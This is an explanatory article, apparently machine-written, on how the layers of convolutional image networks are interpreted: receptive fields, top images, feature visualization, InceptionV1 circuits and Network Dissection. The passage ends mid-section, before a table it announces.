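# What the layers of convolutional networks encode, and how concepts are aligned to their axes

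## Layers, units and axes

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model, most often for images, that works in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The last layer gives the answer, for instance a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers until the answers fit a large set of labelled images, but the labels apply only to the final answer, so the numbers in between are unlabelled. Anyone who wants to understand such a network therefore has two tasks, finding out what a given layer represents and training a layer so that single numbers in its output stand for named properties, such as "striped" or "bed".

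A photograph of an airplane in a blue sky illustrates both. In the first few layers, each number depends on a small patch of the photograph and can reflect little more than blue color or a pale edge. In the last few layers, a number can depend on the whole aircraft. To learn what a layer represents, researchers look for what makes each number rise. If they want named numbers, they decide beforehand that one will stand for "airplane". Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) took the second approach in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, using an 18-layer network that classifies scenes. Their method, concept whitening, places chosen concepts on chosen axes of a layer. When they reserved a number for "airplane" in the second layer, the images that raised it most generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. When they reserved one in the sixteenth layer, the top images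 showed airplanes.

### From pixels to feature maps

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a much smaller grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the photograph. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products to give one number for that position. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that, unlike in an ordinary matrix multiplication, only a few inputs contribute to each output and the same weights apply at every location. A filter that detects an edge in one corner therefore detects the same kind of edge anywhere in the photograph.

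Suppose a 3×3 filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over a patch that is dark (0) except for a bright (1) right-hand column, the weighted sum is 3. Over an evenly lit patch it is 0, because the two outer columns cancel. Over a patch with the bright column on the left it is −3. Most networks then apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps the 3 and turns the −3 into 0, so the output is positive only where the picture goes from dark to bright from left to right. Without a nonlinear step like this between them, any number of convolutions in a row would be equivalent to a single linear transformation, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything more complex.

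A layer applies many filters to the same input. A unit is the output of one filter at every position, and its feature map is the grid of values it produces for one image. Papers also call units channels, filters, nodes or neurons. From the second layer on, the input is the stack of feature maps from the previous layer. Each filter has a slice of weights for every map, so it can combine what different units have detected, such as blue at one point and a pale edge next to it. For example, a 3×3 filter over 64 feature maps has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights.

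Three settings determine the size of a feature map for a given input. The kernel size k is the width of the filter, the stride s is the distance it moves between positions, and the padding p is the number of zeros added at each border. For an input i pixels wide, the output width is (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, rounded down. A 3×3 filter on a 5×5 input without padding gives a 3×3 map at stride 1 and a 2×2 map at stride 2.

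Networks also shrink their feature maps by pooling, which slides a window over each map and keeps one value per window. Max pooling keeps the largest value, and average pooling keeps the mean. A 2×2 window at stride 2 halves the width and height. Pooling also makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. For example, if the airplane moves by a pixel, the largest value in a window often stays the same.

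### One activation vector per position

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) give an example of what these operations produce in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, which describes a network known as VGG after their research group. Its input is 224×224 pixels. Its first layer has 64 units, and the number doubles after each pooling step until it reaches 512. Four pooling steps reduce the width and height from 224 to 14 before the last block of convolutional layers, so each layer in that block produces 512 feature maps of 14×14 values.

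At each of the 14×14 positions, the values of all 512 units form a list of 512 numbers called the activation vector, so one photograph supplies 196 of these vectors. The layer's latent space is the space whose points are these vectors. It has one coordinate, or axis, per unit, so it has 512 axes here. Chen and colleagues treat convolutional layers this way. They take n images, each with d feature maps of h×w values, and rearrange the output into a table with d rows and h × w × n columns, one column per position per image. In the airplane photograph, positions on the fuselage and positions in open sky become separate points in the same space, so we can ask whether the two groups lie apart.

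### How much of the image a unit can depend on

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect its value at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

The sum runs over all layers up to the one in question, including pooling layers, and does not depend on padding. A kernel of width k covers one position and k − 1 steps beyond it. One step in the input of layer l equals the product of all earlier strides in pixels, so each layer adds (k − 1) times that product.

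In a stack of three layers of 3×3 filters with stride 1, each layer widens the receptive field by 2 pixels, to 3, 5 and then 7 pixels. If the second layer has stride 2 instead, its own field is still 5 pixels wide, because its stride affects only the layers after it. The third layer then adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, which makes its field 9 pixels wide.

AlexNet, the 2012 network that made CNNs the standard tool for image recognition, is a more detailed example. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* gives its kernel sizes and strides, and the rule can be applied to these values.

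| Step | Kernel | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

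The last figure matches the one that Araujo and colleagues computed with a program. If the airplane is 150 pixels long, a first-layer unit spans only 11 pixels of that length, enough for a piece of the wing's edge. Training cannot make that unit detect a whole airplane at one position, because most of the airplane's pixels do not affect its value there. Early layers therefore detect edges and colours partly because each unit receives input from such a small area.

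The arithmetic gives only an upper limit on the area that influences a unit. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the unit by more paths through the network than pixels at the rim, so they carry more weight. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a Gaussian curve, and that the effective area is a fraction of the theoretical field. Units in AlexNet's fifth convolution therefore probably use less than their theoretical field of 163 pixels.

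A wide receptive field also isn't enough to make a unit an object detector. Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer, which leaves the receptive field unchanged, and top-1 error was 7% higher. Stacked small filters have an extra ReLU between them and need fewer weights (for C channels, three 3×3 layers use 27C² weights and one 7×7 layer uses 49C²), so two layers with the same receptive field can differ in what they are able to compute. Araujo and colleagues conjecture that a large receptive field is necessary for high-level recognition, but state that it is not sufficient.

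Most work on what layers encode uses AlexNet or one of three later networks, VGG, InceptionV1 and ResNet. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input. VGG uses 3×3 filters almost throughout and has 11 to 19 layers with weights, depending on the version. The 16-layer version has a receptive field of 212 pixels. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, according to the master's thesis *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016). It has 22 layers with weights and runs filters of several sizes in parallel. ResNet adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer to later ones. When a network has several paths, its receptive field is that of the path with the largest one. For the 50-layer ResNet this is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

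### Axes, directions and batch normalization

Each axis of the latent space corresponds to a single unit. A direction is any weighted combination of units, and an axis is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero. In a layer with two units, for example, unit 1 might respond to blue and unit 2 to white. A position showing open sky might then have the vector (3, 0), one showing a white wall (0, 4), and one showing the edge of a wing against the sky (3, 4). Unit 1 has the value 3 for both the wing and the sky, and unit 2 has the value 4 for both the wing and the wall, so neither axis singles out the wing. The direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 gives 1.8 for the sky, 3.2 for the wall and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the wing, so a threshold at 4 separates the wing from both.

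The layer in this example holds the information about the wing, but anyone inspecting its units one by one would miss it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) accept this limit in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, where they measure how well single units match single concepts. They note that a concept often matches a combination of units, and that two representations can be equally good for classification even if one has units that are easier for a person to interpret.

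Units also differ in scale, and many networks correct for that with batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. During training, a network processes images in small batches. For each unit, batch normalization takes the values at every position of every image in the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which gives them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A batch of 32 images with 14×14 feature maps supplies 6,272 values per unit. The network then applies a learned scale and a learned shift, one pair per unit, so that it can undo the normalization where that helps. Ioffe and Szegedy place batch normalization just before the ReLU.

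Batch normalization rescales each unit separately, so it does not change the correlations between units. If unit 1 takes the values 1 and 3 on two images and unit 2 takes 10 and 30, both become −1 and 1, and they still rise and fall together. Whitening also removes the correlations. Ioffe and Szegedy considered it but decided against it because it takes too much computation to find the covariance between all pairs of units and the inverse square root of that matrix. A small batch may also have too few examples to estimate the covariance. Batch normalization was enough to speed up training, but the remaining correlations make it harder to read concepts off axes. If the "airplane" axis rises whenever a "sky" axis does, a high value on the "airplane" axis is weak evidence of an airplane.

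### Concepts and purity

A concept is a property that a person can name and label in images. Zhou and colleagues use six kinds: colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and whole scenes. A concept need not be one of the classes the network learns to predict, and the images that illustrate it can come from outside the network's training data.

Researchers usually train the networks on ImageNet, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes, or on Places365, with 1.6 million images in 365 scene classes. Concept images often come from MS COCO, which has everyday scenes with boxes drawn around 80 kinds of objects. Chen and colleagues cropped the images to these boxes and treated each kind of object as a concept. CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, has labels for attributes such as wing colour and bill shape.

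Testing whether an axis represents its concept requires a single score per image, but a unit produces a whole feature map. The mean of the map suits colours and textures, which spread over the image, while the maximum suits objects, which tend to occupy one place. Chen and colleagues combine the two by applying max pooling to the map and averaging the result.

Purity is how well these scores rank images of the concept above other images, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Suppose two airplane images score 0.9 and 0.6 on the "airplane" axis and three other images score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The airplane scores higher in five of the six pairs of an airplane and a non-airplane, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The ROC curve plots the share of airplanes above a threshold against the share of other images above it, as the threshold falls from the highest score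 to the lowest. The area beneath it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, which is also 5/6. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

Only the order of the scores counts, so an axis can be pure even if its values for airplanes are barely higher than those for other images. Purity also depends on which other images are used. Chen and colleagues rank the images of one MS COCO concept against those of the remaining 79, most of which are things like pizzas, beds and chairs. An axis that only responded to blue backgrounds would separate airplanes from these quite well, but would do much worse with birds and kites.

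## Looking at what units respond to, layer by layer

A purity score measures how well an axis matches a concept chosen in advance. In an ordinarily trained network, no concepts have been chosen for the axes, so researchers first have to find out what raises a unit's value. They collect the images on which the value is highest, mask parts of those images to find the part that matters, synthesize an image that raises the value further, and read the weights that connect the unit to the previous layer. They combine these methods because the results of any one are easy to misread. For example, the top images for a unit that responds to grass could mostly show dogs on grass.

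### Top images and deconvolution

To collect a unit's top images, researchers run a large dataset through the network, record the highest value in the unit's feature map for each image, and sort the images by that value. They then crop each image to the receptive field of the position where the highest value occurred.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet in this way. They showed the nine patches that gave each unit its highest values, instead of only the top one, so that readers could see how much an image can vary while the unit's value stays high. One unit in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background rather than to the objects in front of it, so its nine patches seemed at first to have little in common.

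They found this out with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers in reverse to trace one activation back to the pixels. The deconvnet first sets all other activations in the layer to zero. Then it undoes one layer at a time, in three operations. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so the deconvnet stores these positions during the forward pass and uses them to put each value back in its original position. It then applies a ReLU, which keeps the reconstructed values positive like the originals. Finally, it applies the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to reconstruct the activity in the layer beneath. The result resembles a small piece of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

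In the second layer, Zeiler and Fergus found units that responded to corners and to edges combined with colours. Units in the third layer responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Units in the fourth layer were more specific to classes, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and units in the fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail, and that its stride of 4 caused artefacts in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride to 2, which improved the network's image classification.

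### Masking parts of an image

Masking tests more directly which part of an image matters. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the activity of the strongest unit in the fifth layer and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, both fell when the square covered the dog's face, and the predicted class changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A unit can therefore respond strongly to something that matters little for the classification.

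In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured units' receptive fields by masking parts of images. They compared two networks with the same AlexNet-like design, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 205 categories of scenes. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most out of 200,000 and made about 5,000 copies of each, with an 11×11 patch of random pixels in a different place in each copy. They used the changes in activation from copy to copy to map the pixels that affected the unit. They then centred these maps on the position where the unit had been most active and averaged them.

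These networks have the same theoretical receptive fields as AlexNet, worked out above. In the scene network, the measured width was 17.8 pixels after the first pooling step, compared with a theoretical 19. It was 37.4 of 67 pixels after the second and 72 of 195 after the last. Luo and colleagues later explained such a gap theoretically. Because of this gap, a crop to the full theoretical field includes a large area of the image that did not influence the unit.

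Zhou and colleagues then cropped the top images to the regions each unit responded to and showed 60 of them per unit to paid workers online. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. In both networks, the early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The scene network had more object detectors than the network trained on objects, although it was trained without object labels. Object detectors are useful for recognising scenes because objects are good evidence of a scene. When the researchers reduced photographs of bedrooms to the minimum that the network still classified correctly, the bed remained in 87% of them.

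These results cover only the units for which at least 75% of the images fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer met that standard. For the rest, people looking at the top images could not find a theme that fitted enough of them.

The same study also gives some evidence that later layers depend more on the training task. Zhou and colleagues took a mixed set of object and scene images and listed the 100 that activated each layer most. After the second pooling step, ImageNet pictures made up 55% of the list for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the last layer before the output, the shares were 78% and 24%. The two networks began to differ clearly at the fourth convolution, so findings about early layers probably carry over to other networks better than findings about late ones.

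### Synthesizing an image

Top images can only contain what the dataset contains, and in photographs things come together: wheels with cars, snouts with fur. Activation maximization avoids this by creating an image from scratch. It treats the pixels as the quantities to adjust and leaves the weights as they are. If f(x) is the unit's activation on image x, the aim is to find

x* = arg maxₓ f(x)

and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step that researchers repeat to get there:

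x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

The gradient ∂f(x)/∂x measures how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and η is the step size. Because f is complicated, the procedure finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

The 3×3 filter from the previous section, with −1 in its left column and 1 in its right, gives a simple example. Its output before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the gradient is the filter itself. We start with an even grey patch of 0.5, which gives an output of 0, and set η to 0.1. Each step darkens the left column by 0.1, brightens the right column by 0.1 and raises the output by 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white, and the output is 3, the highest possible with pixels between 0 and 1. The synthesized image shows an edge from dark to bright, which is what the filter detects.

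Plain maximization works less well for units in deeper layers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that it produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit still responds strongly. They do not fully understand why, but think strides and pooling are an important part of the cause, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

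Most of the progress since the first paper on the method, in 2009, has been in suppressing this noise. One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and scale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. Olah and colleagues shift by up to 16 pixels and rotate by up to 5 degrees, over 2,560 steps. They also adjust the image in a form where neighbouring pixels and colours are no longer correlated, which gives better pictures sooner. A third remedy is to use a generative model that produces only realistic images. The resulting pictures are the most convincing but also the hardest to interpret, because it isn't clear which parts come from the unit and which from the generative model.

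A single synthesized image also shows only one of the things that may activate a unit. Jeff Clune of the University of Wyoming and his co-authors give the example of a unit for the class "grocery store", which has to respond to both rows of produce and a shop front. Olah and colleagues therefore synthesize several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For unit 143 in the layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, a single image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all of them showed fur. The dataset images that activated the unit most fit this pattern, and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

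### Reading the weights

These steps all treat the unit as a black box, but its weights show how it computes its value. For a given image, multiplying each value from the previous layer by its weight gives that value's exact contribution. The unit adds up these contributions and a constant, the bias, before applying the ReLU. Even without an image, the largest weights show which units in the previous layer matter most, and whether they raise or lower the value. If we already know what those units respond to, the weights show how the unit combines their responses to produce its own. A circuit is a group of units together with the weights between them.

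InceptionV1 makes this a little harder because many of its units sit behind a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that compresses the previous layer into fewer channels. Researchers multiply the weights on both sides of the bottleneck and ignore the ReLU in between, so the result is approximate for these units.

### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The most thorough application of this procedure is the Circuits project, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. Its researchers sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. They looked at synthesized images, top images, the weights from the previous layer and the weights to the next layer.

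The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter is a small pattern of parallel light and dark bands, and responds to edges running in the same direction. Colour-contrast detectors respond where one colour meets a roughly complementary one, such as blue and yellow. Every vision model the researchers examined starts this way, though InceptionV1's filters are messier than most. The researchers suspect that too little of the training signal reached the first layer, because the network predates batch normalization.

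The second layer, conv2d1, has complex Gabor units. These also respond to edges in one direction, but almost regardless of which side is dark or exactly where the edge lies. Gabor filters tend to come in pairs with opposite signs, and the circuit uses both. If P is the earlier 3×3 edge filter, its opposite, N, has 1 on the left and −1 on the right.

| Patch | P after ReLU | N after ReLU | P + N |
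|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left, bright right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bright left, dark right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Even grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit in the second layer with a weight of 1 on each filter has the values in the last column, so it detects the edge whichever side is bright. Without the ReLU, the two outputs would be 3 and −3, and the sum would always be 0. Combining opposite filters also makes the unit less sensitive to position, because if a filter has several bands, moving the edge by one band reverses the sign of its output and the opposite filter responds instead. This circuit is unusually easy to read because conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, with only one weight for each pair of units.

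The third layer, conv2d2, uses 3×3 filters and can combine several neighboring edges. About a quarter of its units respond to lines, which are longer than the edges detected in earlier layers. It also has detectors for tiny curves and corners, one for very small circles, and more for textures than earlier layers have. These detectors still respond moderately to part of their pattern. For instance, a curve detector responds to a straight edge that touches the curve.

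The fourth layer, mixed3a, has units that detect larger curves, triangles and small circles, and the small-circle units can serve as eye detectors. It also has units that detect the absence of colour. Nearly all the large weights of a black-and-white detector are negative and come from units that detect colours. Suppose the detector has a bias of 1 and weights of −2 on three units, for red, green and blue. In a grey photograph all three are 0, so its value is 1. Over blue sky, where the blue unit has the value 0.8, the sum is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the ReLU turns it into 0. Any other colour has the same effect, so the unit computes "not (red or green or blue)". Detecting the absence of colour may help with classification, since some kinds of ImageNet pictures are more often in greyscale.

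Fifteen units in mixed3a, called high-low frequency detectors, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurred or empty areas on the other. Nobody had expected them, so they are a useful test of whether the procedure can find features researchers don't already have in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes how their weights from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one from units that respond to fine textures and one from units that respond to coarse textures. A detector with fine detail on its left has positive weights from the first group on the left and from the second on the right, and negative weights from each group on the opposite side. All fifteen use the same two groups and differ mainly in how they arrange them. Tests with drawn patterns confirmed that each detector responds to a limited range of directions, and together they cover the full circle. The researchers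 found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

The fifth layer, mixed3b, uses these high-low frequency detectors to find the boundaries of objects. An object in focus often has a blurred background, so a change from fine to coarse detail suggests a boundary. One unit for vertical boundaries combines this cue with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It has positive weights from both fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine detectors, much as a complex Gabor unit adds up two opposite filters. Other units in mixed3b detect fur that parts in a certain direction, spirals, or very small heads.

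### Where the order breaks down

The progression from simple to complex features also begins to break down in this layer. Besides units for boundaries and heads, it contains units that only compare the colour at the centre of a patch with the colour around it, which could equally belong two layers earlier. Many other units have no simple description. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. Automatic labels do not settle such cases. One method matched a unit to cats, but on inspection the unit seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

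The researchers suspect that some of their families of units reflect a real division in the network, but they call many others categories of convenience or say they have little confidence in them. They studied some units for months and many others for a few minutes. The survey is therefore good evidence that certain kinds of unit exist in early layers, but much weaker evidence for what share of the units each kind makes up.

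For the later layers, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a synthesized image for every unit, along with short notes.

| Layer | Examples | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | bookshelves, dog eyes, text | clearly more complex patterns, and the first parts of objects |
| mixed4b | billiard balls, buildings, trees | more context, such as trees with sky and ground |
| mixed4c | wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes | many specific objects |
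| mixed4d | dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes | first units for several unrelated things |
| mixed4e | turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros | particular animal species, and more mixtures |
| mixed5a | candles, traffic lights, brass instruments | images harder to read, subjects often still specific |
| mixed5b | none listed | mostly collages without an evident meaning |

Google Research's short announcement of the work, *Feature Visualization* (2017), summarizes the progression as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. The notes support that order as far as mixed4c, but later units do not simply become more object-like. In mixed4e, the turtle-shell unit also responds to guitars and other fretted instruments, and the sombrero unit to satellite dishes. The objects in each of these cases look alike, but unit 55 in the same layer responds to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues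 conclude from such polysemantic units, discussed in the later section on directions, that single units may not be the right thing to interpret. In mixed5b, the last of these layers, they find hardly any units with a clear meaning.

Which level a unit belongs to can also be a matter of judgement. Unit 406 in mixed4a looks like a detector for upward curves that for some reason also responds at two other angles. Its top images show the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so one can equally call it a detector of tilted circles.

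### What top images leave out

The nine or sixty images that activate a unit most strongly don't show how it responds to the thousands of images that activate it less. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet-like network whose top nine images were all human faces. The unit also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion, so "human face" would have been the wrong label.

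*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one unit over its whole range of activation to see how misleading its strongest images are. Unit 379 in mixed3b is one of ten curve detectors in that layer, each for a different orientation. Its value is positive in 11% of cases, and most of these values are low. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only those might take it for a clock detector.

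One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's values. He drew the same number from each range of values, so that weak responses had as much weight as strong ones. Curves with the right orientation produced the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker ones. Most images with values around zero before the ReLU had straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees. One would expect this pattern if the unit detects curves and has no second, hidden function.

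The result is less clear after accounting for how often each value occurs. Strong responses are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves fall where the unit responds weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues put this down partly to labelling errors. They also weighted each value by its size and frequency to estimate its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output. They attribute the rest to faint curves that the labeller missed and to noise. They could trace the response back to such a curve in many images, but 45% is a large remainder, and only one person did the labelling.

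Curves that the researchers drew themselves give better evidence, because they knew the radius and orientation exactly and the images contained no clocks. Such a curve could raise the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. In a sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), they set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how curve detection works, and its units responded to drawn curves roughly as the trained ones do. The ten trained units leave some orientations uncovered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders, which learn new directions in a layer, fill several of these gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats all the orientations as one continuous structure that both single units and such directions break into pieces.

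### How far to trust synthesized images

Synthesized images help people predict what a unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020), participants chose which of two photographs would activate a unit strongly. With synthesized images as a guide, they were right 82% of the time, against 50% by chance. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when guided by the photographs that activate the unit most. Collecting those photographs is also the simplest step in the procedure.

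More serious doubts come from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, who built networks in which synthesized images are unrelated to what the units do on photographs. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier E that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. This is an easy task, because activation maximization starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. They then connected three more units, which one can write as follows, with k as a large constant:

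B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

A unit can be built to copy one of two other units, depending on whether a classifier detects a photograph or a synthesized image. If the feather unit's value is 8 and the doughnut unit's is 5, the new unit's value is 8 on a photograph and 5 on a synthesized image. Anyone who synthesizes an image to maximize the new unit gets a picture of a doughnut, though on photographs the unit responds only to feathers. Researchers replaced every unit in InceptionV1's last layer in this way, and could make the synthesized image for each one match that of a different unit, or even the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a 50-layer ResNet nearly the same synthesized image, and accuracy did not change at all.

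Nobody would build such a circuit by accident, so this matters mainly to outsiders auditing a network that someone else has trained. Geirhos and colleagues devised a different check for ordinary networks. If a synthesized image of a cat shows what the cat unit in the last layer responds to in photographs, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of activations in every layer of an unmodified InceptionV1. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so a synthesized cat was about as similar to photographs of cats there as a photograph of an airplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

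The check covers only images synthesized for the last layer, where the correct answer is known. It doesn't show that images synthesized for a unit in conv2d2, which has only two layers before it, differ as much from what the unit responds to in photographs. Evidence from weights and drawn patterns, which doesn't depend on synthesized images, also supports the descriptions of the curve and high-low frequency detectors. The descriptions of mixed4a to mixed5b have much less support of this kind.

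Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no improvement to activation maximization can guarantee reliable results for an arbitrary network, because little can be inferred about a function from its highest point. For example, for inputs between 0 and 1, x and x¹⁰ have the same minimum at 0 and the same maximum at 1. But at 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11, so knowing only the extremes isn't enough to tell whether the value there is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof shows that such pairs also exist among trained neural networks, but not how common they are. They advise using synthesized images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at images from the dataset as well.

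Researchers have continued to work on the method despite this. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features learned by a sparse autoencoder, with the usual penalties and random shifts. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) consider the images from current methods too repetitive and often unrecognizable. They steer the synthesized image towards the distribution of activations that real images produce, instead of maximizing an activation. This addresses the difference that Geirhos and colleagues measured, and repeating their layer-by-layer comparison with photographs is the obvious way to find out how much of it remains.

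## Labelling the units of a layer and counting them

Inspecting units by hand, as in the survey of InceptionV1, takes too long to repeat for every network, and two people looking at the same images may describe them differently. An automatic method can label all units by the same rule. Researchers can then count the units in each layer that match colours, textures or objects, and compare layers and networks. The usefulness of these counts depends on what the rule accepts as a match.

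### Comparing a unit with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known of these methods in *Network Dissection*. In a longer follow-up, Zhou and colleagues applied it to more networks. The method needs images with labelled pixels, so the researchers combined five existing collections into a dataset called Broden. Its object, part and material labels apply to single pixels, while its texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has 1,197 concepts, including 584 kinds of objects but only 47 textures.

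The method measures how accurately each unit's feature maps outline each concept, in four steps:

1. Run all Broden images through the network and record the unit's value at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, interpolating between positions, and mark the pixels where the value reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that have the concept's label.

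The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the two areas)

The intersection and union are both totals over the whole dataset, excluding images that have no labels of the concept's kind. The IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit is assigned the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts assigned to at least one unit, so ten units for dogs add only one to the score.

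### What an IoU above 0.04 means

Suppose a unit marks 200 pixels, airplanes cover 1,000 pixels, and the two areas share 60 pixels. The union has 200 + 1,000 − 60 = 1,140 pixels, and the IoU is 60/1,140, or about 0.053. The unit therefore counts as an airplane detector, although 70% of the pixels it marks are not airplane and it misses 94% of the airplane pixels.

Even a unit that marked only airplane pixels would reach an IoU of just 200/1,000 = 0.2 here, because it marks so few pixels. A unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels cannot exceed an IoU of 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of them, and it cannot pass the cut-off for a concept that covers more than 12.5%. An IoU of 0.05 can therefore mean that most of the pixels a unit marks fall outside a small concept, or that all of them fall inside a large one. The best detectors are far above the cut-off. Some units for buses and airplanes exceed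 0.25 in ResNet and in DenseNet, a network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers in the same block.

The threshold on a unit's values also affects which label the unit gets. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the threshold so that units marked more pixels, "brown" became the best match for both a unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses. A threshold stricter than 0.5% missed some objects. Changing the IoU cut-off changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. The counts are therefore better suited to comparing layers and networks than to stating what share of units we understand.

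### Counts by layer in AlexNet

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement using an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scenes. Three people had described each unit's top image patches in a short phrase. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then accepted or rejected the phrases. The counts below cover the units whose phrases the raters accepted, so they are based on people's descriptions rather than IoU matches. The last two rows come from a further round, in which raters saw 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted. They judged whether a description fit most of the images, without knowing whether it was a person's phrase or an automatic label.

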